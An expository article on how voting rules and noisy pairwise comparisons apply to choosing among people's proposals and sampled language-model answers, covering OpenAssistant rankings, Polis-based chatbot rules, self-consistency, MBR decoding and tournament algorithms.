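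### Volunteers who write and rank chatbot replies

Developers of language models also collect data from people who both write and judge replies. In OpenAssistant, an open project to build a chatbot, more than 13,500 volunteers wrote prompts, answered them in the chatbot's role, and rated and ranked replies. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports 461,292 quality ratings and 161,443 messages, 69,614 of which were replies in the chatbot's role.

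The project needed a ranking of the replies to each prompt so that it could train a model to score answers. To merge the volunteers' rankings, Kilcher and colleagues used a variant of ranked pairs, a voting rule by the economist Nicolaus Tideman. Ranked pairs starts with the preference that the most voters share and adds the others from strongest to weakest, skipping any that would complete a cycle. A Condorcet winner always comes first under this rule. In a cycle, the rule ignores the weakest majority. If all the majorities are equally strong, as in the town's vote on the park, the library and the pool, the outcome depends on how the organiser breaks the tie.

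At least under the settings published with the OpenAssistant data, the rule usually amounted to a majority vote among three people, because the settings allowed two replies per message and required three rankings. Two replies can't form a cycle, so the data provide little evidence of how often cycles occur.

The instructions published by LAION, the organisation behind the project, do not specify whether volunteers could rank their own replies. *Ranking assistant replies* states only that people acting as the assistant wrote the replies. *Classifying an assistant reply*, which covers the separate task of rating a single message, does specify that another person wrote the message.

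Volunteers earned extra points on public leaderboards when others ranked their replies highly, so they had a reason to care about the rankings, but also a reason to mark down rivals' replies. A few very active users contributed a large share of the data, so their tastes may have had a disproportionate influence. Under the guidelines, volunteers were supposed to rank replies by accuracy and helpfulness, not personal belief, but a majority of three volunteers can easily prefer a wrong reply.

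### Public votes on rules for a chatbot

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked Americans to write and vote on rules for a chatbot. They used a version of Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's, one at a time. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 people submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. It gives the average as 34 votes per person, but the totals work out to 38 per person and 34 per statement.

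Participants had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before they could add their own. This reduced duplicates and nonsensical entries, but moderators still cut the list to 275. The organisers therefore had to read every statement, although participants did not.

Polis, unlike Borda's and Condorcet's rules, divides participants into opinion groups with similar voting records, estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement, and chooses statements by multiplying these shares together (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, *Polis*, 2021). Suppose one group has twice as many members as another. A statement with 90% support in the larger group and 50% in the smaller has 77% support overall but scores 0.45. A statement with 70% support in both groups scores 0.49 and ranks higher. The rule protects minorities better than a simple count, but it may pass over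 a statement that most people prefer.

Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing list of principles. Merging similar statements left the 75 principles that Anthropic (2023) published. Agree-or-disagree votes don't show which of two popular statements a person prefers, so they aren't enough to find a Condorcet winner or count cycles.

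Polis participants vote on other people's comments, not their own, according to *Participants*, by the Computational Democracy Project, which maintains the software. Polis doesn't show these comments in a uniformly random order. Small and colleagues give a formula under which a comment with no votes gets 81 times the weight of an otherwise similar comment with many votes. This helps new comments catch up, but Lee and colleagues' guarantee assumes that every choice is equally likely.

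Huang and colleagues tested what the votes produced by training one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The test compares two complete lists of principles, so it doesn't show that the voting rule picked the best of the statements people submitted.

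### Thousands of entries and a few votes each

Later consultations have been much larger. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) compiles votes from consultations on Polis and two similar platforms, Remesh and Make.org. The table compares four of these consultations with Anthropic's.

| Consultation | People | Entries | Votes per person | Share of possible votes cast |
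|---|---|---|---|---|
| German tax policy | 1,050 | 25 | 15 | 62% |
| Anthropic's chatbot rules | 1,002 | 275 after moderation | 38 | at most 14% |
| Improving Bowling Green, Kentucky | 2,031 | 896 | 111 | 12% |
| French healthcare | 25,058 | 1,331 | 9 | 0.7% |
| The future of Europe | 54,421 | 4,366 | 16 | 0.4% |

Triads would probably need 15 to 20 comparisons, which is within the range that people have been willing to provide, although comparing two proposals takes more effort than agreeing with one. The proved bound of 177 comparisons is above every average in the table.

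A nearly empty table of votes can still give a good estimate of each entry's popularity. In the consultation on Europe, each entry got about 200 votes on average, enough to measure its approval to within about seven percentage points. Head-to-head results are harder to estimate. If everyone had voted on 16 randomly chosen entries, fewer than one person, on average, would have voted on both entries in a given pair.

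Many platforms use statistical models to predict the missing votes. Lequeu and colleagues found that none of the models they tested gave statistically plausible approval rates for more than 95% of entries in any consultation. The model that best predicted individual votes ranked sixth at preserving the approval rates of different groups. An organiser who chooses a winner from predicted votes may therefore pick an entry that people would have rejected.

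AI agents could also supply the missing judgments by taking part on people's behalf. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Prabhu, 2026) tested such agents with 746 people, although the agents discussed policies and did not judge each other's entries. Participants preferred being represented by agents to giving their views to a single AI model, but most would rather have taken part themselves. In separate experiments, agents had more influence when instructed to be wordier or less cooperative, so a person's influence could depend on how well they instruct their agent.

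A final vote can provide some of the evidence that sampled votes lack. In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, a 2025 study of Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, participants answer questions anonymously and evaluate some of each other's answers on Remesh, then vote on the collective statements that result. A trial of Triadic Consensus could also end with a vote. If the organiser asked 400 randomly chosen participants to vote between the winner and a strong rival, the result would usually be within five percentage points of a full vote.

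## What a vote means when the candidates are sampled model answers

In a consultation, the people who write proposals also have opinions about each other's. Answers sampled from a language model have no opinions, so an organiser who wants to run triads on 1,000 of them must first decide how to assign each answer's vote. An answer's vote can go to whichever of the other two in its triad is more similar to it, just as a resident votes for the budget closer to their own, or to whichever one a judge says is better. The first method leads to a central answer, and the second leads to the best one, but only after a small fix to the protocol.

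### Similarity votes and majority voting

Suppose a model answers a maths problem 1,000 times, and every solution gives a final answer of either 12 or 15. Two solutions count as similar if their final answers match. In a triad with two 12s and one 15, the 12s vote for each other and the 15 must vote for one of them, so a 12 wins. The majority in each draw converts the minority, as with the red and blue balls, so the coin-toss formula applies even though the solutions don't lie on a line. An answer that starts with R of the 1,000 solutions wins with the same probability as getting fewer than R heads in 999 coin tosses.

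| Samples with the correct answer | One random sample is correct | Triads return the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 450 | 45% | 0.1% |
| 480 | 48% | 10% |
| 500 | 50% | 50% |
| 520 | 52% | 90% |
| 550 | 55% | 99.9% |

Triads are therefore a slightly noisy majority vote. Nobody would use them here, because a computer can count the final answers without any comparisons. Sampling many solutions and returning the most frequent final answer is usually called self-consistency.

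Voting can do worse than taking a single sample, as the first row of the table shows. Bahuguna (*When Self-Consistency Backfires*, 2026) measured how often this happens with two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions. A vote among 64 samples was less likely to be right than one sample on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Voting still raised average accuracy by three or four percentage points because it helped a lot on some of the other questions.

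With more than two final answers, the correct one doesn't need a majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right only 30% of the time but whose errors are all different. Triads would also find the correct answer here. Suppose the organiser picks a random winner whenever all three final answers differ. Let p be an answer's share of the balls and S the sum of the squared shares, which is the probability that two random balls match. The answer then gains 3p(p − S) balls per round on average, so its share tends to grow if it exceeds S. If the correct answer has 30% and 70 wrong answers have 1% each, S is 0.097, so the correct answer grows and the wrong ones shrink. If one wrong answer has 40% and only the remaining 30% is scattered, S is about 0.25. Both large answers grow at first, but the wrong one grows faster and will almost certainly win.

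Similarity votes work when errors are scattered, and how scattered they are depends on the model. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same two models with their reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. On one set of maths problems, for example, the probability rose from 30% to 49% for the larger model. But reasoning also made the models right more often. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 37% to 14%, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

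### Choosing the most typical sample

Translations and essays hardly ever match word for word, so there is nothing to count. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, or MBR, replaces exact matches with a similarity score u. For N samples, it returns the sample h with the highest average score against all the samples y:

(1/N) × Σ u(h, y).

Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, show that self-consistency is the special case of MBR in which u is 1 if two final answers match and 0 otherwise. They also show that MBR is equivalent to range voting, in which every voter gives every candidate a score and the highest total wins. The samples are both the voters and the candidates, as people are in Goel and Lee's protocol. But an MBR voter scores each candidate by how similar it is to itself, while a triad member only reports which of the other two is closer.

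If similarity falls as distance grows, the MBR winner is the sample with the smallest total distance to the others. Statisticians call this point the medoid. It is the generalized median restricted to answers the model produced. *Hyperparameter-Free Approach for Faster Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Jinnai and Ariu, 2024) uses this connection to borrow faster algorithms for finding the medoid.

According to *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), real similarity scores are often asymmetric and may break the triangle inequality, so they don't always behave like distances. Triads can still work when the triangle inequality fails, but not when scores are asymmetric. If A resembles B more than B resembles A, each answer in a triad can get one vote, and a rule that treats ties as cheating would wrongly remove all three. Averaging the scores in both directions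 prevents this.

### Finding the centre by asking about three items

People can often judge which items are alike even when they can't put a number on the similarity. In *The Crowd-Median Algorithm*, Heikinheimo and Ukkonen (2013) ask workers to pick the odd one out from three items at a time. The item that workers pick least often is the estimated centre of the set.

Kleindessner and von Luxburg (2016), in *Lens Depth Function and k-Relative Neighborhood Graph*, ask instead which of three items best represents the other two. For example, most people would pick the off-road vehicle from a sports car, a fire truck and an off-road vehicle. The most central item is formally the one opposite the longest side of the triangle, which is also the winner of an honest triad. An item's lens depth is the number of triples in which it is the most central, and they estimate the medoid as the item with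 the greatest lens depth. Goel and Lee had suggested the same score in 2012, as a variant of Borda's rule that gives an item one point for every possible triad it wins.

The two questions can give opposite results. Suppose the answers form two equal clusters, far apart, with a single answer halfway between them. The halfway answer is the odd one out in the half of its triples where the other two items come from the same cluster, and the most central in the half where they come from different clusters. A typical cluster member is the odd one out in a third of its triples and the most central in another third. The halfway answer therefore comes last under Heikinheimo and Ukkonen's rule and first by lens depth.

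Kleindessner and von Luxburg regard this as a defect in the older rule, since a measure of centrality should be greatest at the centre of a symmetric distribution. They believe lens depth has this property but found an error in the published proof. For sampled answers, the better result is less obvious, because a lone answer between two clusters may be a muddle of both.

Scoring triads without copying the winners has a benefit and a cost. In Goel and Lee's circle of 6,400 voters, the voter at the centre won only 30% of runs because she often lost her one ball early. She has by far the highest lens depth, winning about two-thirds of her triads against one-third for everyone else. By a rough calculation, 110 votes per voter would identify her with 99% probability, compared with 235 for repeating the whole protocol 20 times.

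On a line, however, lens depth is almost flat near the median. Among 10,000 proposals, the median wins 50% of its triads and a proposal 50 places away wins 49.995%. Telling the two apart would take roughly 100 million triads for each. Copying does far better there because it stops using votes on proposals that have already lost.

### Reducing the number of similarity scores

MBR needs a score for every pair, so 512 samples require 512 × 511, or about 262,000, if the score depends on the order. Jinnai and Ariu describe several ways to reduce this:

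- Compare every candidate with a small random set of references. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, prove that, under certain assumptions, the loss from using n references shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.
- Use a cheap score to shortlist candidates and an expensive one to choose among them.
- Merge the references into a single average representation, if the score allows it.
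- Drop candidates as soon as they are unlikely to win.

Jinnai and Ariu's own method belongs to the last group and uses correlated sequential halving. With an eighth of the full budget, it would compare all 512 candidates with the same 7 random references and discard the worse half, then compare the remaining 256 with 14 references, the next 128 with 28, and so on. Using the same references for every candidate matters because an unusual reference lowers all the scores together and has less effect on their order. In their experiments, the method was four to eight times faster than full MBR and only slightly less accurate. *Ultra Fast Medoid Identification via Correlated Sequential Halving* (2019) reports that the original algorithm needed 10 to 100 times fewer comparisons than earlier adaptive methods on film ratings and genetic data.

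These savings may hardly reduce the total time. *Quit While You're Ahead* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested two older methods on translation with up to 512 candidates. One drops unpromising candidates early, and the other calculates only some of the similarity scores and estimates the rest. They made the whole process only 1.01 to 1.05 times faster, because both still generate every candidate. Chen and colleagues instead generate eight candidates at a time and stop when the best score levels off. At their middle setting, this made MBR 1.47 to 2.66 times faster, with little or no loss of quality.

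The balance changes when an AI judge supplies the similarity scores, since each comparison is then another call to a large model. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) describes using such a judge directly as computationally prohibitive and mentions earlier work that trained a substitute that needs less computation.

If the answers have a simple structure, such as numbers, a program can calculate the central answer directly, without any comparisons. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) finds that for many structures this takes on the order of M steps for M samples, while choosing among the samples takes M² comparisons. As with the compromise flavours on a grid, the result may be an answer that nobody submitted.

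### Quality votes and the best answer

Suppose a perfect judge casts all the votes. In a triad of different answers, the best gets two votes and the second best gets one, so there are no ties and the best answer always wins.

The published protocol can still lose the best answer, because a name that comes up twice in a draw wins without a vote. Suppose there are three answers with one ball each. A quarter of the first draws that change anything contain all three names, and the best answer wins immediately. The rest contain one name twice, and that answer takes another's ball. Only two names are then left, so every later draw repeats one of them and the judge never votes. Quality plays no part in these runs, so the best answer wins only a third of them, which brings its overall chance of winning to one half.

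To fix this, we ask the judge to compare the two names whenever a draw contains exactly two. The best answer then never loses a ball and is certain to win eventually.

The coin-toss formula no longer applies because its proof requires each voter's favourite to be their own proposal, and here all the voters have the same favourite. The proof also requires the preferences to fit a line, which they still do, since the organiser can arrange the answers from worst to best and every voter prefers the better answer. If the best answer is red and the rest are blue, one red ball turns two blue ones red, whereas under similarity votes the two blue balls would outvote it.

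Triads also take many votes to find the best answer. Each ball is drawn about three times over n rounds, and early on the best answer gains two balls each time one of its balls is drawn, so its number of balls grows exponentially at a rate of about 6 per n rounds. Growing from one ball to 10,000 takes about 1.5n rounds (ln(10,000)/6 ≈ 1.5), or about 46,000 votes. In general, the number of votes is on the order of n log n. A knockout needs 9,999 comparisons, the minimum for any method that relies on comparisons, because every answer except the best has to lose at least once.

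A judge that can score answers one at a time doesn't need comparisons. *When is more search useful?* (2026) contrasts MBR, whose computation grows quadratically with the number of candidates, with quality reranking, in which a model estimates the quality of each translation separately and the system returns the one with the highest score. Reranking N candidates takes N evaluations. An organiser would choose comparisons only if they were more reliable than separate scores.

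### When the centre is not the best answer

Suppose 1,000 attempts at a proof include three correct ones, and the other 997 make the same attractive mistake. Similarity votes have practically no chance of choosing a correct proof, while a perfect judge would certainly choose one. An original essay among typical ones has the same problem. If it is further from all the others than they are from each other, it is at one end of the longest side in every triad that includes it, so it can't win a vote. Bertsch and colleagues point out that such an outlier may be "dramatically better or worse" than the consensus, and similarity can't show which.

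In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) studied three models that answered 150 competition maths questions 16 times each. When the majority answer was wrong, the correct answer was among the 16 samples 43% of the time. A perfect judge choosing among the samples could therefore have corrected 43% of the errors, and the rest needed new answers.

More reasoning by the same model rarely changed the result. Evidence from programs helped more. Ma and Zhang had each model write eight programs to solve the problem, and they replaced the majority's answer if at least six of the programs agreed on a different one. This corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none, but there were too few questions to rule out a small risk of new errors.

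The centre can also be a bad answer when there are several good ones. In an example from Eikema and colleagues, a customer's router keeps losing its connection, and the prompt asks for either repair steps or an email requesting a replacement, but not both. The samples include two sets of steps, three emails and one reply that mixes the two formats. Standard MBR picks the mixture, which breaks the instructions.

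To see how common this is, they built 3,000 sets of candidate replies that differed in purpose, emotion or format, and checked whether MBR's choice was also the most central reply of its own type. It was in 36% of cases with one common similarity score and 48% with another. One remedy is to group the replies first. Another is to ignore similarity scores below a cutoff, so that only close neighbours count. On a test of instruction following, their methods raised the chosen replies' win rate against GPT-4o by up to 13.7 percentage points.

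Triads would be less likely to pick a lone mixture. Under the coin-toss formula, a mixture with 500 answers on each side of it on a line has a 2.5% chance of winning. But the winner would usually come from the inner edge of one of the clusters, so it would be one of the less typical members of its type.

Quality votes are not safer in general, because a quality score can be badly wrong about a single answer, and a larger sample gives it more chances to be. A central answer depends on many samples, so one strange sample can hardly change it. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) describes this difference for a score based on a model's internal activations. As the number of samples grew, majority voting benefited from a stronger consensus, while the score picked outliers more often.

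### Statements for a divided public

A typical answer is sometimes what people want, for example when a statement is supposed to represent a town's residents. But a statement that is typical of a model's samples may not be typical of public opinion. If 80% of the sampled statements favour a tax rise, similarity votes will favour one too, even if most residents oppose it. The samples can stand in for the public only if they reflect its opinions in the right proportions.

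Letting people vote on the statements avoids this problem. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in the UK in which groups of about five people wrote down their opinions. A language model turned these opinions into possible group statements. The participants chose one, criticised it, and then chose a final version.

The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas machine, which Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) examine in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*. It samples 16 statements, predicts how each group member would rank them, and keeps the winner. Once it has four such winners, the members themselves rank them. Both stages use the Schulze rule, which elects a Condorcet winner whenever one exists.

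Chooi and colleagues argue that a Condorcet winner may be the wrong target. Suppose 99 of 100 sampled statements are neutral and one insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insulting statement to each neutral one, the insulting statement is the Condorcet winner.

The proposed alternative is the proportional veto core. A group that makes up a share t of the voters can block a statement if all its members prefer more than a share 1 − t of the possible statements to it. For example, if a statement insults 10% of the population, that minority can block it by preferring more than 90% of the possible statements to it. Here the minority prefers 99%, so it can block the insult. With a tolerance ε, the preferred share must exceed 1 − t + ε. The share of statements is measured by how often the model produces each kind, so whoever chooses the model or the prompt also influences which statements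 each group can block.

An organiser can find such a statement by sampling voters and statements. With pairwise questions, n sampled voters and m sampled statements require on the order of nm comparisons, and Chooi and colleagues prove that no method can do better in the worst case. For 100 of each, that is roughly 10,000 comparisons, or 100 per voter, probably several times what triads would require on a line.

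If the public is deeply split, there may be no single satisfactory statement. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) identifies groups of people with similar opinions, has a language model write one statement for each group, and presents the statements together.

### Judges who disagree about what is good

Most real judgments combine the two kinds of vote. A resident wants a budget that fits their views and also adds up. Suppose voters are separate from the statements, everyone agrees on each statement's quality, and a statement's value to a voter is its quality minus its distance from the voter on a line. Then the voters who prefer one statement to another are all on the same side of some point on the line. With an odd number of voters, the median voter is always in the majority, so their favourite is the Condorcet winner. This may be a well-written statement away from the centre. The winner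 is the central statement if quality hardly varies, and the highest-quality statement if quality varies a great deal.

The result depends on everyone agreeing about quality. If annotators disagree about whether accuracy, brevity or warmth matters most, their votes can form a cycle, like the town's votes on the park, the library and the pool, and there may be no Condorcet winner.

Researchers also combine the two aims deliberately. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) adds an MBR term to a quality score, and *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) builds a quality score into the similarity measure. The organiser has to decide how much quality to give up for typicality, as each voter does in the example above.

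AI personas can supply differing values without recruiting people. Chooi and colleagues had ChatGPT write statements and rank them from the perspectives of different imagined people. Each persona could vote on the others' statements, which restores Goel and Lee's setting of voters who are also candidates. But the votes reflect only how the model imagines these people. In the same experiments, statements that a language model wrote to find common ground did well when the model had suitable information about the population and much worse when it didn't.

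Disagreement and error look the same if the organiser asks for only one vote per pair. If 60% of annotators prefer A to B, a randomly chosen annotator votes for A 60% of the time, and so does a single judge who knows that A is better but makes mistakes 40% of the time. Asking the same annotator again helps to distinguish disagreement from error, because people with different values usually repeat their votes, while a judge who makes random mistakes often changes theirs.

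## How many noisy comparisons it takes to find the best candidate

A judge that makes random mistakes can eliminate the best answer, and the obvious protection is to ask for more votes. As a baseline, if a judge is always right and its preferences are transitive (A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C), a knockout tournament finds the best of n candidates in n − 1 matches.

Without transitivity, the winner of a knockout might lose to a candidate it never met. The town's vote on the park, the library and the pool always produces a knockout winner, although no option beats both of the others. *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes* (2024) describes a two-stage method by Ariel Procaccia that deals with this:

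1. Run a knockout. A Condorcet winner can't lose a match, so if there is one, it wins.
2. Match the winner against every candidate it hasn't met. If it beats them all, it is the Condorcet winner. If it loses even once, there is none.

The winner of the knockout has already met at least ⌊log₂ n⌋ candidates, so the total is at most 2n − ⌊log₂ n⌋ − 2 matches, or 19,985 for 10,000 proposals. No method can guarantee fewer. *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* (2016) credits Balasubramanian and colleagues with the same result in 1997, 11 years before Procaccia. Without assuming transitivity, finding the winner takes only about twice as many matches, but every match must have a reliable result. To get reliable results, the city would need all its residents to vote in all 19,985 matches.

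### Settling for the top 1 percent

An organiser who would accept any candidate in the top 1% can ignore most of the pool. If they draw 299 candidates at random, the chance that none is in the top 1% is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. A knockout among those 299 takes 298 matches, whether the pool contains 10,000 candidates or 10 million. For the top 0.1%, the organiser needs 2,995 candidates to keep that chance below 5%. If the candidates are a language model's responses, the organiser only has to generate the ones in the sample.

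Whether the top 1% is good enough depends on how quality varies. Among 10,000 competent budgets, the hundredth best is probably almost as good as the best. But if only three in every 1,000 attempts at a proof are correct, most of the top 1% are wrong. In that case, 299 attempts have only a 59% chance of including a correct one, and it takes 998 to raise that chance to 95%.

### Random errors in a knockout

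Suppose a judge picks the better of any two candidates 80% of the time, with independent errors. In a knockout among 1,024 candidates, the best must win ten matches. With one vote per match, it wins all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. With nine votes per match, the majority is right 98% of the time, so the best candidate wins all ten matches 82% of the time. This takes 9,207 votes instead of 1,023.

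The extra votes help only if the judge's errors vary from vote to vote. A model that misreads a proof may misread it the same way in all nine votes. If every repeated vote gives the same answer, the best candidate's chance stays at 11%.

Computer scientists call such errors persistent. Comparing a candidate with new opponents can still help if the errors for different pairs are independent. For error rates below 25%, Geissmann and Penna (2025), in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, give a method that takes on the order of n log n comparisons and, with high probability, puts every candidate within O(log n) places of its true rank. *Optimal Sorting with Persistent Comparison Errors* (2018) reports that no method can guarantee a bound of lower order than log n on how far a candidate lands from its true rank.

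Some error in choosing the best candidate is unavoidable. The best and second-best of 1,024 candidates each beat about 80% of the other 1,022, so only the match between the two helps to tell them apart, and it gives the wrong result 20% of the time. Even with the results of all 523,776 possible matches, nobody could identify the best candidate with more than 80% probability. A judge who always prefers longer answers is worse, because the same bias affects many pairs and new opponents don't cancel it out.

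### Spending the votes in the right rounds

If the errors are independent, taking nine votes per match in every round uses the 9,207 votes inefficiently. *Computing with Noisy Information* (Feige, Raghavan and colleagues, 1994) begins with the obvious method, which makes an error unlikely in each of the N − 1 matches. To keep the total risk of failure below Q, each match can have only about a Q/N chance of error. That takes on the order of log(N/Q) votes per match and N log(N/Q) in total.

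Feige and colleagues then show that the log N is unnecessary. Half of all the matches take place in the first round and a quarter in the second, so extra votes in later rounds add little to the total. Their schedule, which they compare to the NBA championship, has one game per match in the first round, three in the second, five in the third, and so on. The total is only about 3N games however many rounds there are. The risk of losing the best candidate also falls quickly enough from round to round that the total risk stays bounded.

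Multiplying the number of games in each round by a constant times log(1/Q) reduces the risk of error to Q, for a total of O(N log(1/Q)) comparisons. Feige and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Sorting all the candidates requires N log(N/Q) comparisons, so an organiser who needs only a winner can use fewer comparisons by not ranking everyone.

An organiser can also stop a match early, for example once one candidate leads by three votes. With 80% accuracy, the better candidate then wins with probability 64/65, or 98.5%, after an average of 4.8 votes. This is slightly more reliable than a fixed nine votes and uses about half as many. Even if the two candidates are equally good, the match takes nine votes on average. The table compares these schedules for 1,024 candidates and 80% accuracy.

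| Votes per match | Total votes | Best candidate wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in every round | 1,023 | 11% |
| 3 in every round | 3,069 | 33% |
| 1, 3, 5, ... 19 | 3,049 | 62% |
| 9 in every round | 9,207 | 82% |
| 7, 9, 11, ... 25 | 9,187 | 92% |
| Until one leads by 3 | about 4,960 | 86% |
| Until one leads by 3, then 4, ... then 12 | about 6,710 | 98% |

The rising schedules also stay more accurate in larger contests. With a million candidates, nine votes in every round would find the best one only 67% of the time, but the schedule that starts with seven votes would find it 92% of the time with about the same total number of votes.

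Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions*, found the exact price when the error rate p is known and the acceptable risk δ is very small. The expected number of comparisons is close to

n ln(1/δ) / [(1 − 2p) ln((1 − p)/p)],

and no method can do better. For 1,024 candidates, 20% errors and a 2% risk, this comes to about 4,800 votes, so the last knockout in the table is within a factor of 1.4 of it.

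To reach this limit, Zhu and colleagues first find the best candidate in a small random sample. They compare every other candidate with that one until the evidence is clear, then hold a contest among the few that seem better. Most candidates drop out after one match against a strong opponent, whereas in a knockout a mediocre candidate may survive several rounds against other mediocre ones.

In a knockout, one unlucky loss eliminates the best candidate. Feige and colleagues also describe a tournament without this weakness. Candidates sit on a binary tree, and each small contest is between a parent and its two children. The winner takes the parent's place and the losers take the children's places, from which they can climb back. The best candidate moves up on average, so occasional losses only delay it. When many contests run at the same time, the tournament takes O(log(N/Q)) rounds, and the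 total number of comparisons stays of the same order.

### When any correct answer will do

Losing the best candidate is harmless if another good one wins. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, analyse a knockout in which each sampled solution is either correct or incorrect. They make two assumptions about the problem:

- The model produces a correct solution with some probability above zero.
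- For every pair of one correct and one incorrect solution, the judge picks the correct one with a probability above one half. Repeated comparisons have independent errors.

Let p be the share of correct solutions in one round and a the probability that a match between a correct and an incorrect solution goes the right way. The winner of a match is correct if both solutions are correct, which has probability p², or if exactly one is and it wins, which has probability 2p(1 − p)a. The share in the next round is therefore

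p + (2a − 1)p(1 − p).

Chen and colleagues treat a as the lowest accuracy for any pair of one correct and one incorrect solution, so the formula gives a minimum for the share of correct solutions. As long as a is above one half, that share grows in every round and approaches 1. With 1% correct solutions, 80% accuracy and one vote per match, a knockout among 1,024 samples returns a correct solution 62% of the time.

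The same arithmetic applies if "correct" means "in the top 1% of what the model produces". One vote per match therefore saves the single best of 1,024 candidates only 11% of the time, but finds a candidate in the top 1% almost six times as often. There are two ways to raise the 62%:

- Sampling 8,192 solutions, still with one vote per match, raises it to 94% and takes 8,191 votes.
- Keeping the 1,024 samples and using three votes per match also raises it to 94%, but takes only 3,069 votes and no new samples.

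Chen and colleagues prove that both ways work in general. If only the number of samples N grows, the risk of failure falls as a power of N. If the number of comparisons per match, K, grows as well, the risk falls exponentially and is at most

(1 − g)^N + ⌈log₂ N⌉ e^(−2K(c − 0.5)²),

where g is the probability of generating a correct solution and c is the judge's accuracy. The first term is the risk that there is no correct solution among the samples. The second is the risk that one particular correct solution loses a match on its way through the tournament.

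The formula understates the success rate because it ignores the chance that another correct solution wins. For g = 0.01 and c = 0.8, it guarantees 95% success with 512 samples and 33 comparisons per match, or 16,863 comparisons in total. The round-by-round calculation gives a 99% success rate with 1,024 samples and five comparisons per match, or only 5,115 in total.

The second assumption is strong because it must hold for every pair. Suppose a model solves a problem 90% of the time, but its wrong solutions all contain the same persuasive mistake, and the judge prefers them to correct ones 60% of the time. The share of correct solutions then falls every round, reaching 57% after ten, so the organiser would have done better to return a random sample. More votes per match would make this worse, because a majority of such votes is wrong more often than a single vote.

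A second judge can sometimes help. Chen and colleagues give the example of one judge that is right 70% of the time on one problem and only guesses on another, and a second judge with the opposite strengths. If the organiser splits the votes equally between them, a randomly chosen vote is right 60% of the time on both problems.

### Average win rates instead of elimination

Chen and colleagues also propose a league, in which each solution meets several random opponents and the one with the highest average win rate wins. A knockout with enough votes per match finds a Condorcet winner if there is one, while a league is meant to find the solution with the highest Borda score, which may be a different one.

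Suppose a persuasive wrong answer beats both the correct answer and ordinary wrong answers 60% of the time, while the correct answer beats ordinary wrong answers 90% of the time. If most of the samples are ordinary wrong answers, the correct answer has the higher average win rate and wins the league. In a knockout, it would probably lose if it met the persuasive answer.

The league fails in the opposite case. If the correct answer beats every rival 55% of the time, and one wrong answer beats all the other wrong ones 95% of the time, that wrong answer has the higher average win rate. A knockout with enough votes per match would choose the correct one.

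The guarantee for the league requires some correct solutions to have a higher average win rate than every incorrect one, by a margin Δ. The judge may still be consistently wrong about certain pairs. For 1,100 solutions, Δ = 0.3 and a 5% risk, the theorem requires about 1,050 comparisons per solution, or 1.15 million altogether. Chen and colleagues needed far fewer in practice. With 16 solutions, comparing each with four or five opponents worked about as well as comparing it with all 15.

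### Candidates that are almost equally good

A fixed accuracy of 80% is a simplification. Judges usually find it harder to choose between two good answers than between a good and a bad one, and if the best two are almost equal, finding out which is better can take arbitrarily many votes. Theorists therefore often accept a candidate that the best one beats with probability at most ½ + ε.

They also need some rule that connects one comparison with another. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, and that A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. The common assumptions differ in what they require of the match between A and C:

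| Assumption | A must beat C |
|---|---|
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least 70% of the time |
| Medium stochastic transitivity | at least 60% of the time |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 50% of the time |
| Stochastic triangle inequality | at most 80% of the time |

In the last row, A's advantage over C (the excess above 50%) can't be larger than the other two advantages added together.

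*Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues, 2017) assumes strong transitivity and the triangle inequality. Its knockout tournament finds an acceptable candidate with probability at least 1 − δ in O((n/ε²) log(1/δ)) comparisons, which is optimal up to a constant factor. In each round, the best remaining candidate may lose to a slightly worse one, but the triangle inequality ensures that the final winner is worse than the best candidate by at most the sum of these small gaps.

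The method therefore divides the tolerance ε among the rounds, giving each about 21% less than the one before. A smaller tolerance requires more votes per match, so each round needs about 1.6 times as many per match as the last. Since the number of matches halves each round, the total number of votes still grows only in proportion to n.

The constants are very large, though. With ε and δ at 0.05, the published settings allow more than 20,000 votes on a single first-round match. A match stops earlier if the result is clear, but the guarantee for close matches requires far more votes than is practical.

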